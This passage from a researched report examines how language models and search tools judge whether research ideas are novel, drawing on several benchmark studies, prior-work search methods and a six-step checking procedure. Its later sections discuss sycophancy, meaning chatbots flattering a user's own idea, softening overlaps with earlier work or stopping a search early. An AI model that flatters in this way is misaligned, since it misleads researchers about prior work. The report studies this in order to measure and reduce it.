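Keyword search did very badly, as expected. More surprisingly, replacing about two papers in ten cut the successes from 52 to eight (second row). This could happen if the re-ranker's extra papers were usually the closest precursors, since one such paper is enough to show that any of these ideas is not new. But the drop is so steep that someone else needs to repeat the experiment. The experiment also included no new ideas, so it doesn't measure how often the full system wrongly rejects them.

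### Measuring how crowded an area is

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, avoid asking a language model for a verdict at all. Their algorithm, Relative Neighbor Density, compares an idea's surroundings in the literature with the surroundings of similar papers. It starts with embeddings of the idea and of millions of abstracts, and finds the 100 abstracts closest to the idea. For the idea and for each of these 100 neighbours, it then calculates the average distance to the 50 nearest abstracts:

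ND = (1/50) × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₅₀)

Each *d* is the cosine distance between two embeddings, which is 0 if they are identical. Despite the name, a higher ND means a less crowded spot. The novelty score is the percentage of the 100 neighbours whose ND is no higher than the idea's. If the idea has an ND of 0.30 and 82 neighbours have an ND of 0.30 or less, the idea scores 82.

Ranking an idea against its neighbours makes scores comparable across fields. Some fields publish many more similar abstracts than others, so a distance that is unusual in one may be ordinary in another. Wang and colleagues tested this by treating recent papers as novel and highly cited older ones as no longer novel. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

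| Method | Computer science | Medicine | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Neighbor Density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to the five nearest abstracts | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ten retrieved papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

The mixed set combined novel papers from medicine with older papers from computer science. The simple distance measure did slightly better than the new algorithm, Relative Neighbor Density, on computer science papers alone, but did worse than guessing on the mixed set. Relative Neighbor Density performed well on both.

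However, the test is rough. The "novel" computer science papers are from 2024, and the others are among the most cited from 2015 to 2020. Famous papers attract imitators and so have many similar papers around them, so the algorithm may be detecting age and fame more than novelty. Lin, Peng and Fang (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, take a similar shortcut by treating the newer paper in each of 15,000 pairs as the more novel.

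The algorithm can also miss an exact copy of an idea, which matters a great deal for false novelty claims. Suppose an idea's 50 nearest abstracts lie at an average distance of 0.30, and somebody adds an exact copy of the idea to the database. The copy, at distance 0, replaces the farthest abstract, at perhaps 0.33. The average falls only to about 0.293, so the score hardly changes. Relative Neighbor Density can suggest that few people work in an area, but it can't rule out that one of them has already published the idea.

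### Training a search to match ideas

Ordinary embeddings often place two texts on the same topic closer together than two descriptions of the same idea. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a retriever, the program that finds candidate papers, to place descriptions of the same idea closer together instead. They had GPT-4o mini summarise the main idea of each paper in a collection, then write variations that reworded the idea, kept only part of it, or added something, such as a piece of another idea.

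Training then rewarded the retriever for placing each variation near its original and away from every other paper. For a variation *g* of the original *s*ᵢ, it minimised

loss = −log [ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ, *g*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(*s*ⱼ, *g*)/τ) ]

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings, the sum runs over all the original ideas, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches from distant ones. The loss is small when the variation is much more similar to its own original than to any other original idea.

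The table shows how often one of the trained retrievers ranked the original among its first 20 results for papers on language processing.

| What the variation does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the idea | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Keeps part of the idea | 0.962 | 0.979 |
| Adds something to the idea | 0.397 | 0.467 |

Even before training, rewording an idea did not make earlier work much harder to find. Additions to the idea were a bigger obstacle, and training helped only a little with them. A search is therefore more likely to miss the earlier work when a researcher has unknowingly extended someone else's idea than when they have repeated it exactly. This is a problem because many ideas in the middle of the five-point rubric are extensions of this kind.

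These figures probably overstate how well the retriever works. The original was always in the collection, and GPT-4o mini wrote both the training and test examples. People disguise ideas less predictably, by using another field's vocabulary or burying an idea in a longer argument.

Better retrieval improved verdicts. When a language model from DeepSeek judged the novelty of 100 ideas in language processing, half of them old, its accuracy was 61% with papers from the untrained retriever and 75% with papers from the trained one. In marketing, where the untrained retriever already did well, accuracy rose only from 73% to 75%.

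### What the indexes hold

A retriever can only return documents in its index. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex gather records of academic works from publishers, preprint servers and other repositories, so both cover preprints well. OpenAlex has a category for dissertations but may miss a thesis that is only on a university's website. Google Scholar crawls the web, and its guidelines for website owners allow journal articles, conference papers, theses, preprints and technical reports, but not news or magazine articles.

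None of the three aims to cover blogs or forums. Google Scholar may list a LessWrong post because a paper has cited it, but the entry won't include the post's text to search. Otherwise, a post usually appears in these indexes only if its author writes it up as a paper. This is a serious gap in AI alignment, where people often publish ideas first, and sometimes only, on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

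An index can also include a work but omit the part that matters. Wang and colleagues collected 36 million PubMed records, but only about 25.4 million had both a title and an abstract, so the algorithm could not use the rest. Abstracts also leave out a great deal. The solution to Erdős problem 1089 was a remark inside a 1981 paper, and a search of abstracts would probably have missed it.

A search for the hidden-goals test should therefore include the forums. LessWrong's own search also covers Alignment Forum posts, because these appear on both sites. Adding "site:lesswrong.com" to a query in an ordinary search engine restricts the results to LessWrong and sometimes turns up posts that the site's own search ranks low. Both methods depend partly on wording, so the researcher should try several descriptions. A chatbot asked "What else might people call a test that looks for goals a model is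 concealing?" might suggest "hidden objectives", "deceptive alignment" or "auditing game".

A chatbot with web search can also look for the post directly if the prompt names the forums and asks for links. The prompt "Find LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts that propose a test like this under any name" is better than "Is this new?" for the same reason that Sawhney's question worked better than Barreto's. The researcher should then open the links and read the comments, where readers may have pointed to earlier posts.

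Asking people is also worthwhile. Within a few hours, a reader of Bloom's site spotted the 1977 paper that Barreto, Price and GPT-5.2 had missed. But asking means revealing the idea, which some researchers don't want to do before publishing.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose that, before searching, a researcher puts the probability that a precursor exists at *p*. The search has a hit rate *r*, the probability that it finds a precursor if there is one. If it finds nothing, the probability that a precursor exists anyway is

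*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]

If the probability that somebody has already had the idea is *p* = 0.7 before the search, and the search has a hit rate of *r* = 0.8, an empty search lowers that probability to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.30), or about 0.32. With a hit rate of 0.95, it falls to about 0.10.

The starting estimate of 0.7 has some support. In the DeepMind study, nine of the 13 correct answers to the intended questions (0.69) turned out to be old, and Tao's remark that solutions had turned up in most previous cases also puts the figure above one half. Both concern AI answers to already published questions. A researcher with an unusual question in a small field might start lower, and someone whose chatbot proposed the idea might start higher.

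It is harder to measure how often a search finds the earlier work, but Gupta and Pruthi's disguised papers allow a rough estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when given the source paper and 51.3% when it had to rely on a Semantic Scholar search. If it recognised a source equally well in both cases, the search found the source about 58% of the time (0.513 / 0.888). Search tools have improved since those tests, which used 2024 models.

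| Basis for the hit rate | Hit rate | Probability that a precursor exists after an empty search, starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' trained retriever, extended ideas | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Gupta and Pruthi's disguised copies, Semantic Scholar search | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Assumed | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Assumed | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Liu and colleagues' untrained retriever, reworded ideas | 0.99 | 0.02 |

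The calculation assumes that the researcher never mistakes an unrelated paper for a precursor and always recognises a real one on seeing it. It also assumes that a precursor either exists or doesn't, but many ideas have partial precursors, for which a single probability is not very informative.

A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If two searches each have a hit rate of 0.8 and their failures are unrelated, two empty results leave a probability of about 0.09 that a precursor exists. But if both use Semantic Scholar, both will miss a precursor that isn't in it. If there is a 60% chance that an index holds the kind of source in question, even a perfect search of that index, repeated any number of times, leaves a probability of 0.48. For the hidden-goals test, one search of LessWrong is likely to help more than a fifth search of the academic indexes.

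Researchers can estimate their hit rate, the share of relevant works their search finds. They pick ten works of the kind they might be missing, such as forum posts from a few years ago, describe each idea in their own words, and run the usual search with each description. If the search finds seven of the ten, the hit rate is roughly 0.7. An empty search would then lower the probability that earlier work exists from, say, 0.7 to 0.41. With only ten works, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the remaining probability could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.20. This estimate is still better than relying on a feeling that the search was thorough.

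### Work that no search can find

People sometimes have an idea long before they publish it. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians challenged AI systems with First Proof, a set of ten problems whose proofs they had finished but not yet published. If an AI system had solved one, no literature search could have matched the result to an earlier source, even though a mathematician had already proved it.

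Even the mathematicians had trouble telling what was public. They had tested the questions on language models beforehand to make sure no answers were in the training data. Soon after the challenge began, a solution to one of the problems surfaced online. Martin Hairer, who had set the problem, had overlooked a partial proof on his own website. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had preserved it.

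Unpublished work doesn't count as earlier work here, so a verdict of "new" can be correct even when somebody else made the discovery first, but that verdict doesn't settle who deserves credit. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reported the response of a research group in Copenhagen, which says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

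A literature search can't settle that disagreement if the findings were unpublished. The useful evidence would be records showing what the group told Claude, when, and whether any of it could have reached the people or models behind Anthropic's result. Researchers who discuss unpublished ideas with chatbots have a reason to keep dated notes and transcripts. To find out whether a rival has the same unpublished idea, they have to ask the few groups likely to be working on it.

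## Why the verdict can stay wrong with the earlier work in view

Giving the model the LessWrong post that the researcher found does not always correct the verdict. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, two models recognised about 89% of disguised copies when given the source paper, but the test covered only the recognition of copies. A novelty verdict also requires deciding how much a partial overlap matters, and recent experiments show that models do this badly and inconsistently even when there is no user to please.

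### Adding a copy to the literature

Liu and Zhai tested the easiest case, whether a system lowers a paper's novelty score when the earlier work contains more of the paper's content. They reason that the score must fall whatever the right score is, so their test needs no human ratings. They took 100 papers on each of ten AI research topics and had each system score each paper against a pool of earlier papers on the same topic. Then they changed the pool and repeated the scoring.

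The table shows the share of papers whose score fell after each change. An unchanged score counts as a failure.

| System | How it compares | Exact copy added | Paraphrase added | A quarter of the paper's claims added, spread over several papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest paper | Embeddings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Relative Neighbor Density | Embeddings | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
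| AutoResearchClaw's check | Shared words | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| NovaScore | A language model checks each claim against the pool | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| AI Scientist's judge | A language model searches the pool and reads what it finds | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| RAG-Novelty | A language model scores the paper with a summary of its neighbours | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

RAG-Novelty's score usually stayed the same even when the pool contained the paper itself, word for word. Liu and Zhai think this system condenses the retrieved work too much for it to be useful. AI Scientist's judge reads the retrieved text and did much better, but its novelty estimate still did not fall for three papers in ten. Its search may have caused some of those failures. That figure comes from GPT-4o mini, an old model, and covers only three of the ten topics.

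The embedding methods caught nearly every copy. This fits the earlier calculation that a copy hardly changes the Relative Neighbor Density score, because a drop of any size counts as a pass. A user who sees only the final score might not notice such a small drop.

A language model can judge novelty well when it has to cite its evidence. OpenNovelty, a system that writes an assessment and cites the papers behind it, traced every exact copy and at least 96% of paraphrases to the planted paper. When the planted claims were spread over several papers, it still traced 76% to 78% of cases, and it raised no false alarms on 99 papers with nothing planted. The test covered 100 papers on two topics.

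Real precursors are harder to detect. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases, because some other paper was usually closer. The named paper had a median rank of eight among the neighbours, so a judge given only the five nearest papers would have missed it at least half the time. NovaScore moved in the right direction as often as in the wrong one, 47 times each.

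### Grading ideas that overlap in part

In RINoBench, every judge receives the idea together with the related work, so no search can fail. Schopf and Färber tested seven models on 277 of the 1,381 ideas and measured accuracy with F1. For each of the five scores on the rubric,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For each score, TP is the number of ideas the model correctly gave it, FP the number the model wrongly gave it, and FN the number that deserved it but got another. Macro-F1 is the average of the five F1 values, so the 15 ideas in the lowest category count as much as the 87 in the middle one.

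The best model, GPT-5, reached a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100. No model gave the lowest score, "not novel", to any of the 15 ideas that human reviewers had given that score. The last two rows of the table are not from the study, but are calculated from the number of test ideas at each score to show what somebody could achieve without reading the ideas.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Average distance from the reviewers' score, in points |
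|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.0 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| Always answering 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Picking a score at random | about 18.5 | 1.44 |

Random guessing has a slightly higher macro-F1 than GPT-5, mainly because it sometimes gives a 1 or a 5. The models' scores are only about one point off on average, which Schopf and Färber find somewhat reassuring, but always answering 3 gives a smaller average error. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, which are seldom far from the correct score on a five-point scale.

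The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and the text supported almost all of its claims.

With only 15 ideas, a model that recognised one such idea in ten would still miss all of them about a fifth of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). Chance is a less likely explanation because all seven models missed all 15, but the labels may partly explain the result.

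The scores come from reviewers who rated "novelty and significance" together, whereas the rubric reserves a 1 for ideas whose every aspect already exists. A model that reads the rubric literally may have good grounds for giving a 2 or a 3 to an idea that merely failed to impress reviewers. Liu and Zhai found signs of this overlap between novelty and quality in reviews from the same two years. They took the 100 papers that reviewers rated highest for technical novelty and the 100 rated lowest, and this split matched the conference's accept and reject decisions 93.5% of the time. Among accepted papers alone, none of the novelty systems they tested produced scores that tracked the reviewers' novelty ratings. The ratings therefore partly measure quality, which is hard to judge from a short summary of the idea.

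RINoBench also does not cover cases like that of the researcher with the hidden-goals test. It takes the related work for each idea from the submission's own references. If a reviewer's objection rested on a paper that the submission did not cite, Schopf and Färber dropped the idea from the benchmark, because nothing in the supplied material supported the objection.

A further problem is that the papers date from 2022 and 2023, so most of the tested models were probably trained on them and on later writing about them. A model might treat a paper as earlier work because the paper was in its training data, or might judge an idea novel because it later became influential. The benchmark cannot show whether either happened.

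### How the wording moves the verdict

Sternlicht and colleagues used newer papers, submissions to ICLR 2026, and took their labels from the reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted every statement in the reviews that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these statements without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 47.

The researchers kept only clear cases. The 154 "novel" ideas come from the highly rated ICLR papers described earlier. The 145 "lower-novelty" ideas come from rejected papers with ratings in the bottom tenth of their area, whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised. The labels therefore mix novelty with quality, though they should make the two groups easy to tell apart.

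A second set keeps the 154 novel ideas and replaces the others with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of a research area and wrote one idea in a single attempt. Nobody rated these ideas individually, and the researchers assumed each was less novel than the top-rated human idea paired with it.

To check this, a computer science professor spent about five hours on 30 pairs without knowing which idea was whose. In 25 of the pairs, the best judge had picked the machine's idea or called a tie. The professor chose the human idea all 30 times and found none of the machine's ideas novel. This is encouraging because those 25 pairs were the most likely to break the assumption. But it is one person's opinion on 30 pairs, most of them drawn from the judge's errors on one generator's ideas.

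Six models served as judges, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. In some tests, they were asked which of two ideas was more novel. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the pairs that included a machine-generated idea, counting a tie as half right.

| Judge | Detailed criteria | "Which was judged novel?" | "Which is novel?" | Detailed criteria and five abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
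| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 82.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 | 76.3 |

The prompt in the third column told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. The prompt in the fourth column did not mention the reviewers. With that change, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to below chance, a drop of 52.6 percentage points if ties count as wrong. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only about 6 points.

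One possible explanation is that mentioning reviewers leads a model to predict what experts in the field would say, while the plain question leads it to pick whichever text sounds more original, but the experiment cannot confirm this. Differences in writing style are a less likely explanation, because when the researchers rewrote all the ideas as plans in a shared format, the same prompt changes had effects in the same direction, and GPT-5.4 did even worse on the plain question.

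The detailed criteria included a warning against crediting haphazard combinations of common methods. Removing this and two related warnings lowered every judge's score on these pairs by between 5 and 13 points. Without the warnings, judges seem more willing to accept a combination of familiar methods as a new idea. A user who just asks a chatbot "is this new?" doesn't give it these warnings.

The weak labels do not affect the finding that judges are unstable. If two prompts lead a judge to opposite answers about the same pair of ideas, at least one answer is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. Changing the prompt also reversed about a quarter to a third of verdicts on average in comparisons between idea-generating systems, where the right answer is unknown.

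### What the retrieved papers change

Supplying related work did much less than changing the prompt. Five abstracts raised the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by nearly 11 points each (last column). They made little difference to three of the other judges, and GPT-5.4 scored about 4 points lower, a change small enough to be chance.

Results were equally uneven when judges assessed one idea at a time. On the set with machine-generated ideas, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, by about 5 points of macro-F1. On the set of human ideas, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each improved by about 6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 did not change.

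Weak retrieval could have explained this, so Sternlicht and colleagues also built a judge that could run its own web searches without limit. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the others, at a very high reasoning setting. On the set with machine-generated ideas, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.78. That was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five ready-made abstracts, and its difference from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 was within the noise. The searching judge cost ten times as much.

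Two specialised systems did worse than a plain prompt on the human ideas. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, the Idea Novelty Checker scored 0.56 and AI Scientist's judge scored 0.65, while the same model with a plain prompt and low reasoning effort scored 0.74. Judging the whole set cost $2.43 with the plain prompt, against $30 and $78 with the specialised systems. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Idea Novelty Checker, whose definition of novelty includes unique combinations of known parts, while the labels reflect a top conference's standards.

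The experiment shows that more related work does not reliably help a model decide whether a partly familiar idea is new enough. It does not show that finding the closest precursor is useless, because the test kept the closest matches out. The test's ideas come from real papers, so a search could return an idea's source paper. To prevent this, the experimenters excluded anything published after 1 March 2025, more than six months before the submission deadline, and told the searching judge to ignore any paper that was essentially the idea itself. They had to do this, but the same instruction would make a judge ignore the LessWrong post if it described the researcher's test exactly.

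### Three ways that related work misleads a judge

On the set of 308 ideas that included machine-generated ones, GPT-5.4 got 22 verdicts wrong with the abstracts that it had got right without them. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases closely, choosing only ideas that the judge had got right in all three runs without the abstracts and wrong in all three with them. They found three patterns in these cases.

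*One close paper decides the verdict.* One idea was that when a group of AI agents interprets images and one agent describes something that isn't in the picture, the others repeat and amplify the mistake. Reviewers valued the new setting, and without the abstracts the judge labeled the idea novel. The search then returned a 2024 paper about the same kind of snowballing error in vision-language models. The judge described the multi-agent framing as "somewhat new" but rejected the idea on the grounds that the paper had anticipated most of it.

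*Each part matches a different paper.* The judge dismissed the idea mentioned earlier after seeing one paper on each of its two concepts, both mathematical tools for measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without the abstracts, it had recognised both concepts as old but had given credit for combining them.

*The supplied papers do not contain the idea.* The "broad combination of known components" that the judge later accepted was a proposal by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a system that learns taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. The search found papers on predicting smells, predicting tastes and retrieving recipes. None of them did everything at once, so the judge decided that the proposal "does appear novel".

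The prompt probably encouraged this last mistake, because it defined novelty "in relation to the provided related work". The judge treated five abstracts as the whole literature and set aside what it already knew. A researcher with the hidden-goals test would run into the same problem after attaching five papers on AI deception but not the LessWrong post, because the model could truthfully report that none of the five proposes the test.

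The first two patterns produce false rejections, and only the third produces false novelty claims. Retrieval can therefore make a model stricter about one idea and more lenient about another. The three patterns come from ten cases with one judge and rely on its stated reasons, which may not be what drove its verdicts. The abstracts also corrected some mistakes, since GPT-5.4's overall score on this set rose by about 2 points.

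The direction of error also depends on the model. AI Scientist's judge, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was better at recognising new human ideas than old ones (F1 of 0.74 and 0.56). The same system running on GPT-5.4 rejected nearly everything, and its F1 on new ideas was 0.29. In the role of a strict reviewer, GPT-5.4 didn't have the general bias towards calling ideas new that RINoBench seemed to show.

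### What judges take for originality

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) looks at research questions, which come before any method and are easier to compare. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, draws on 746 recent computer science papers. For each paper, language models identified the earlier works that most influenced it and reconstructed the questions it set out to answer, giving 1,434 questions in total. Human checkers read a sample of 50 questions and agreed that the papers addressed them.

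Six models then read the same earlier works and wrote five questions each. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions for originality, whether they addressed a gap, and non-obviousness. The non-obviousness scale ran from 0 for a trivial follow-up to 3 for a striking angle. The judges could see the earlier works and were told to use nothing else.

When the judges scored each question by itself, GPT-5.5's best question beat the paper's question on non-obviousness in 27% of cases, counting only cases where both judges agreed. When they saw the questions side by side, this rose to 49%. Two experts in the field made the same comparison for 50 of the cases, without knowing where the questions came from.

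| Who judged | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' figures favor GPT-5.5 because they compare the best of its five questions with one from the paper. If a judge scored at random and never tied, the best of five would win five times out of six, or 83%, which is close to Gemini's figure. The judges' preference for machine-written questions may therefore be weaker than it looks. The experts' preference is harder to explain this way, since they usually rejected a question that had been selected for its high score. But the two experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the cases, so their judgments are not a firm standard.

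The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stuck close to the papers it was given. Sinhahajari and colleagues then had the judges rate how much each question depended on a source paper's own method or results, from 0 to 3. GPT-5.5's least dependent question averaged 1.17, while the papers' questions averaged 0.47. When the same judges compared the breadth of the questions in the 50 pairs, they found the paper's question broader 82% and 90% of the time. The judges recognized the narrowness when asked about it, but they hadn't counted it against the questions when scoring novelty.

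The rubric gives full marks for originality to a framing that doesn't appear in the supplied papers, so even a narrow question can earn them. For example, the researcher might ask whether the LessWrong test still works when the prompts are in French. The post doesn't cover French prompts, so a judge could give the question a 3 for originality, though any reader of the post might have thought of it. The judge that accepted the taste-and-smell system made a similar mistake by treating absence from a few papers as evidence of novelty.

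Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that experts' sense of non-obviousness goes along with breadth. This fits Expert 1, whose choices matched the judges' breadth ratings in 72% to 76% of cases, better than Expert 2, whose choices matched in 46% to 50%. When the researchers changed the instructions so that Gemini wrote broader questions, the originality score that the Gemini judge gave its questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90, but both experts still usually preferred the papers' questions. Narrowness is therefore probably only part of what the judges miss.

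Embeddings did not detect it either. By the usual measure of similarity, the papers' own questions were closer to the earlier works than the machine-written ones. A text can be an obvious next step even if its embedding is far from those of everything in the literature.

### Judging error without a user

None of these studies shows the judge a user who hopes for praise. The prompts cast the model as a reviewer or ask for a score on a rubric, and the judges in RQ-Bench were told to treat all candidates equally and not to guess which a human had written. By the definition used here, the mistakes are judging errors. These studies do not estimate how often flattery causes a false novelty claim.

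One small reservation is that a weak ownership cue may have inflated some scores. Schopf and Färber checked that the ideas in RINoBench were in the first person, and many of the abstracts that Sternlicht and colleagues used contain "we propose" or "we introduce". A model could take this wording as its user's own. Sharma and colleagues found that "I wrote this" was enough to make a chatbot's feedback more positive. RQ-Bench avoids this problem because research questions don't mention who wrote them.

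Schopf and Färber also suggest that models give so many arguments "in an attempt to satisfy the user". GPT-5 gave nearly as many additional arguments for novelty as the reviewers had given in total. But the experiment didn't vary who was asking or what they wanted, so this explanation is a guess. Training on human ratings could have made models generous to every idea, including ideas that belong to nobody, or it could equally have taught them that long answers score well.

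### Whether a search corrects flattery

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, but flattery could still distort a verdict that comes with links. The model chooses what to search for, when to stop and how to describe what it finds, and a tendency to agree with the user could affect all three.

Queries are the least visible of these choices. A researcher who writes "my new method for exposing concealed goals using paired prompts and a permutation test" may lead the model to search for all those details at once. Hardly any document will match them all, so the search will return almost nothing. A query about the central idea alone, such as "detecting hidden objectives in language models", has a better chance of finding the LessWrong post. Sternlicht and colleagues guarded against this by having the model write queries as a conference reviewer assessing the idea's novelty, and by telling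 it to look for work that overlaps with only part of the idea. A user asking for help with a paper doesn't give the model that role.

The stopping point matters even if the queries are good. Suppose each query has a 40% chance of finding the post, independently of the others. After *n* queries, the chance that the model has missed it is

(1 − 0.4)ⁿ

If queries fail independently, a model that stops at the first empty result misses the post 60% of the time, compared with 36% for one that stops after two queries and 8% for one that tries five. Somebody trying to refute the idea has more reason to keep searching after an empty result than somebody trying to confirm it, who already has the answer they hoped for. Real queries tend to fail together, so extra ones would help less than in this calculation.

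After finding the earlier work, the model has to interpret it. Two texts always differ, and a model inclined to agree can call the earlier post "complementary" or say it "focuses on a different setting". GPT-5 gave many additional arguments for novelty in RINoBench, which suggests that models can easily come up with such differences even when nobody is hoping for them. A user's stake in the idea would only need to make the model give those differences more weight.

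This argument is about what could happen. To show that it does happen, an experiment would have a model search for the same old idea under two conditions, one with a neutral prompt and one with the idea presented as the user's own, and compare both the searches and the verdicts. The novelty studies above did not vary the user, and the sycophancy experiments by Sharma, Atwell and their colleagues did not have the model search. Shapira and colleagues presented some wrong answers as the output of a lookup tool, but they chose that output themselves, so the models did no searching of their own.

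In those last experiments, the models followed an apparently reliable source more often than they followed the user, so a retrieved post might outweigh the user's hopes. But those sources contained explicit answers, whereas the LessWrong post contains no statement that the researcher's idea is old. The model has to infer that by comparing the post with the idea, and the judging errors described above show how uncertain this comparison is even for a neutral judge.

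A variant of the two-by-two design could measure where flattery enters. The experimenter has the model search under both prompts and saves the pages that it opened. Fresh sessions with web search turned off then receive each set of pages and give a verdict, again under both prompts. Suppose that 100 ideas are all old and that the model correctly says so this many times (the numbers are invented):

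| | Verdict under a neutral prompt | Verdict on the user's own idea |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from a neutral search | 60 | 42 |
| Pages from a search for the user's own idea | 45 | 28 |

In the neutral column, searching on the user's behalf lowers the number of correct verdicts by 15, even though the judge has no user to please. In the top row, a stake in the idea lowers it by 18, even though the pages come from a neutral search. If a real experiment found only the second effect, passing a chatbot's links to a fresh session would be enough to correct its verdict. If it also found the first, the fresh session would have to do its own search.

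A researcher with one idea can try a small version of this. If the original chat did not open the LessWrong post but several fresh neutral searches do, something in the original conversation probably affected the search. The cause might have been a tendency to please the researcher, or the model might have copied the researcher's vocabulary into its queries. Asking for one neutral search in the researcher's own words and another in plainer terms would help distinguish these causes.

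## Asking the question and reporting the answer

The comparisons described so far can show why a model's verdict on novelty was wrong. A researcher who has not yet asked for a verdict can prevent many of these errors by asking for it last.

### A procedure in six steps

For the hidden-goals test, the steps might look like this.

1. *Write the idea as a claim, without its author.* "Comparing a model's answers to paired prompts can expose goals that it conceals" is a claim. "My new method for exposing concealed goals" names an owner and assumes the answer. An idea with several parts needs one claim for each part, because earlier work may contain some parts and not others.
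2. *Ask for the closest precursors.* "Which papers, theses or forum posts come closest to this claim, under any name? If you know of none, say so." The answer also supplies vocabulary for the search.
3. *Search.* Cover the academic indexes and the forums, in at least two vocabularies, and add the results to the list.
4. *Compare the claim with one precursor at a time.* Give a fresh session the claim and the full text of one precursor. Ask what the precursor already contains and what the claim adds.
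5. *Ask for the verdict last, in more than one wording.* Give another fresh session the claims, the precursors and the comparisons. Ask for a score on the five-point rubric, then in separate sessions ask which claims the earlier work already contains, and whether reviewers in the field would call the idea novel.
6. *Take the remaining candidates to a person who knows the field.* Show them the two or three closest precursors and any claim on which the wordings disagreed.

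| Step | Error it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim without author | Flattery | A few minutes, and the model loses true background, such as a month of fruitless searching |
| 2. Closest precursors | Missing knowledge, especially failure to recall | One session, plus time spent checking for invented references |
| 3. Search | Missing knowledge | Usually most of the work |
| 4. One precursor at a time | Judging error, and flattery that softens an overlap | One session for each precursor |
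| 5. Verdict last | Judging error that depends on the wording | Several runs of each wording |
| 6. Expert | All three | An expert's time, and showing somebody the idea |

The expert step is quick only if the list is short, since the professor who checked pairs of ideas for Sternlicht and colleagues needed about ten minutes per pair. Each study below bears on one or two of the steps, but none tests the whole sequence.

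### Asking for a verdict or for a refutation

A researcher who asks a model "Is this new?" may get only a yes, which leaves nothing to check. Asking "Who has done this?" instead asks the model for prior work that would refute the novelty claim, and a useful answer names a work that the researcher can open.

Models' answers to yes-or-no questions also depend heavily on wording. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about both so that a model's own preference cancelled out. Models said yes 48% of the time to questions like "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the question also named the other option, and 71% to questions like "Should I go with Luna?" Adding "I've settled on Luna" to the first question raised agreement in 105 of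 the 106 models, by an average of 24 percentage points across all models.

Asking "Is this new, or has somebody already published it?" may therefore draw fewer yeses than asking "Is this new?" But naming a cat is a very different task from judging novelty, and the remaining yeses would not necessarily be more accurate.

Sounding unsure doesn't help either. When the question named one option, models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 points more often than with the same sentence ending in "right?" Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" but 14 points more often with "maybe?" A model that disagrees with "This is new, right?" may still agree with "I think this might be new".

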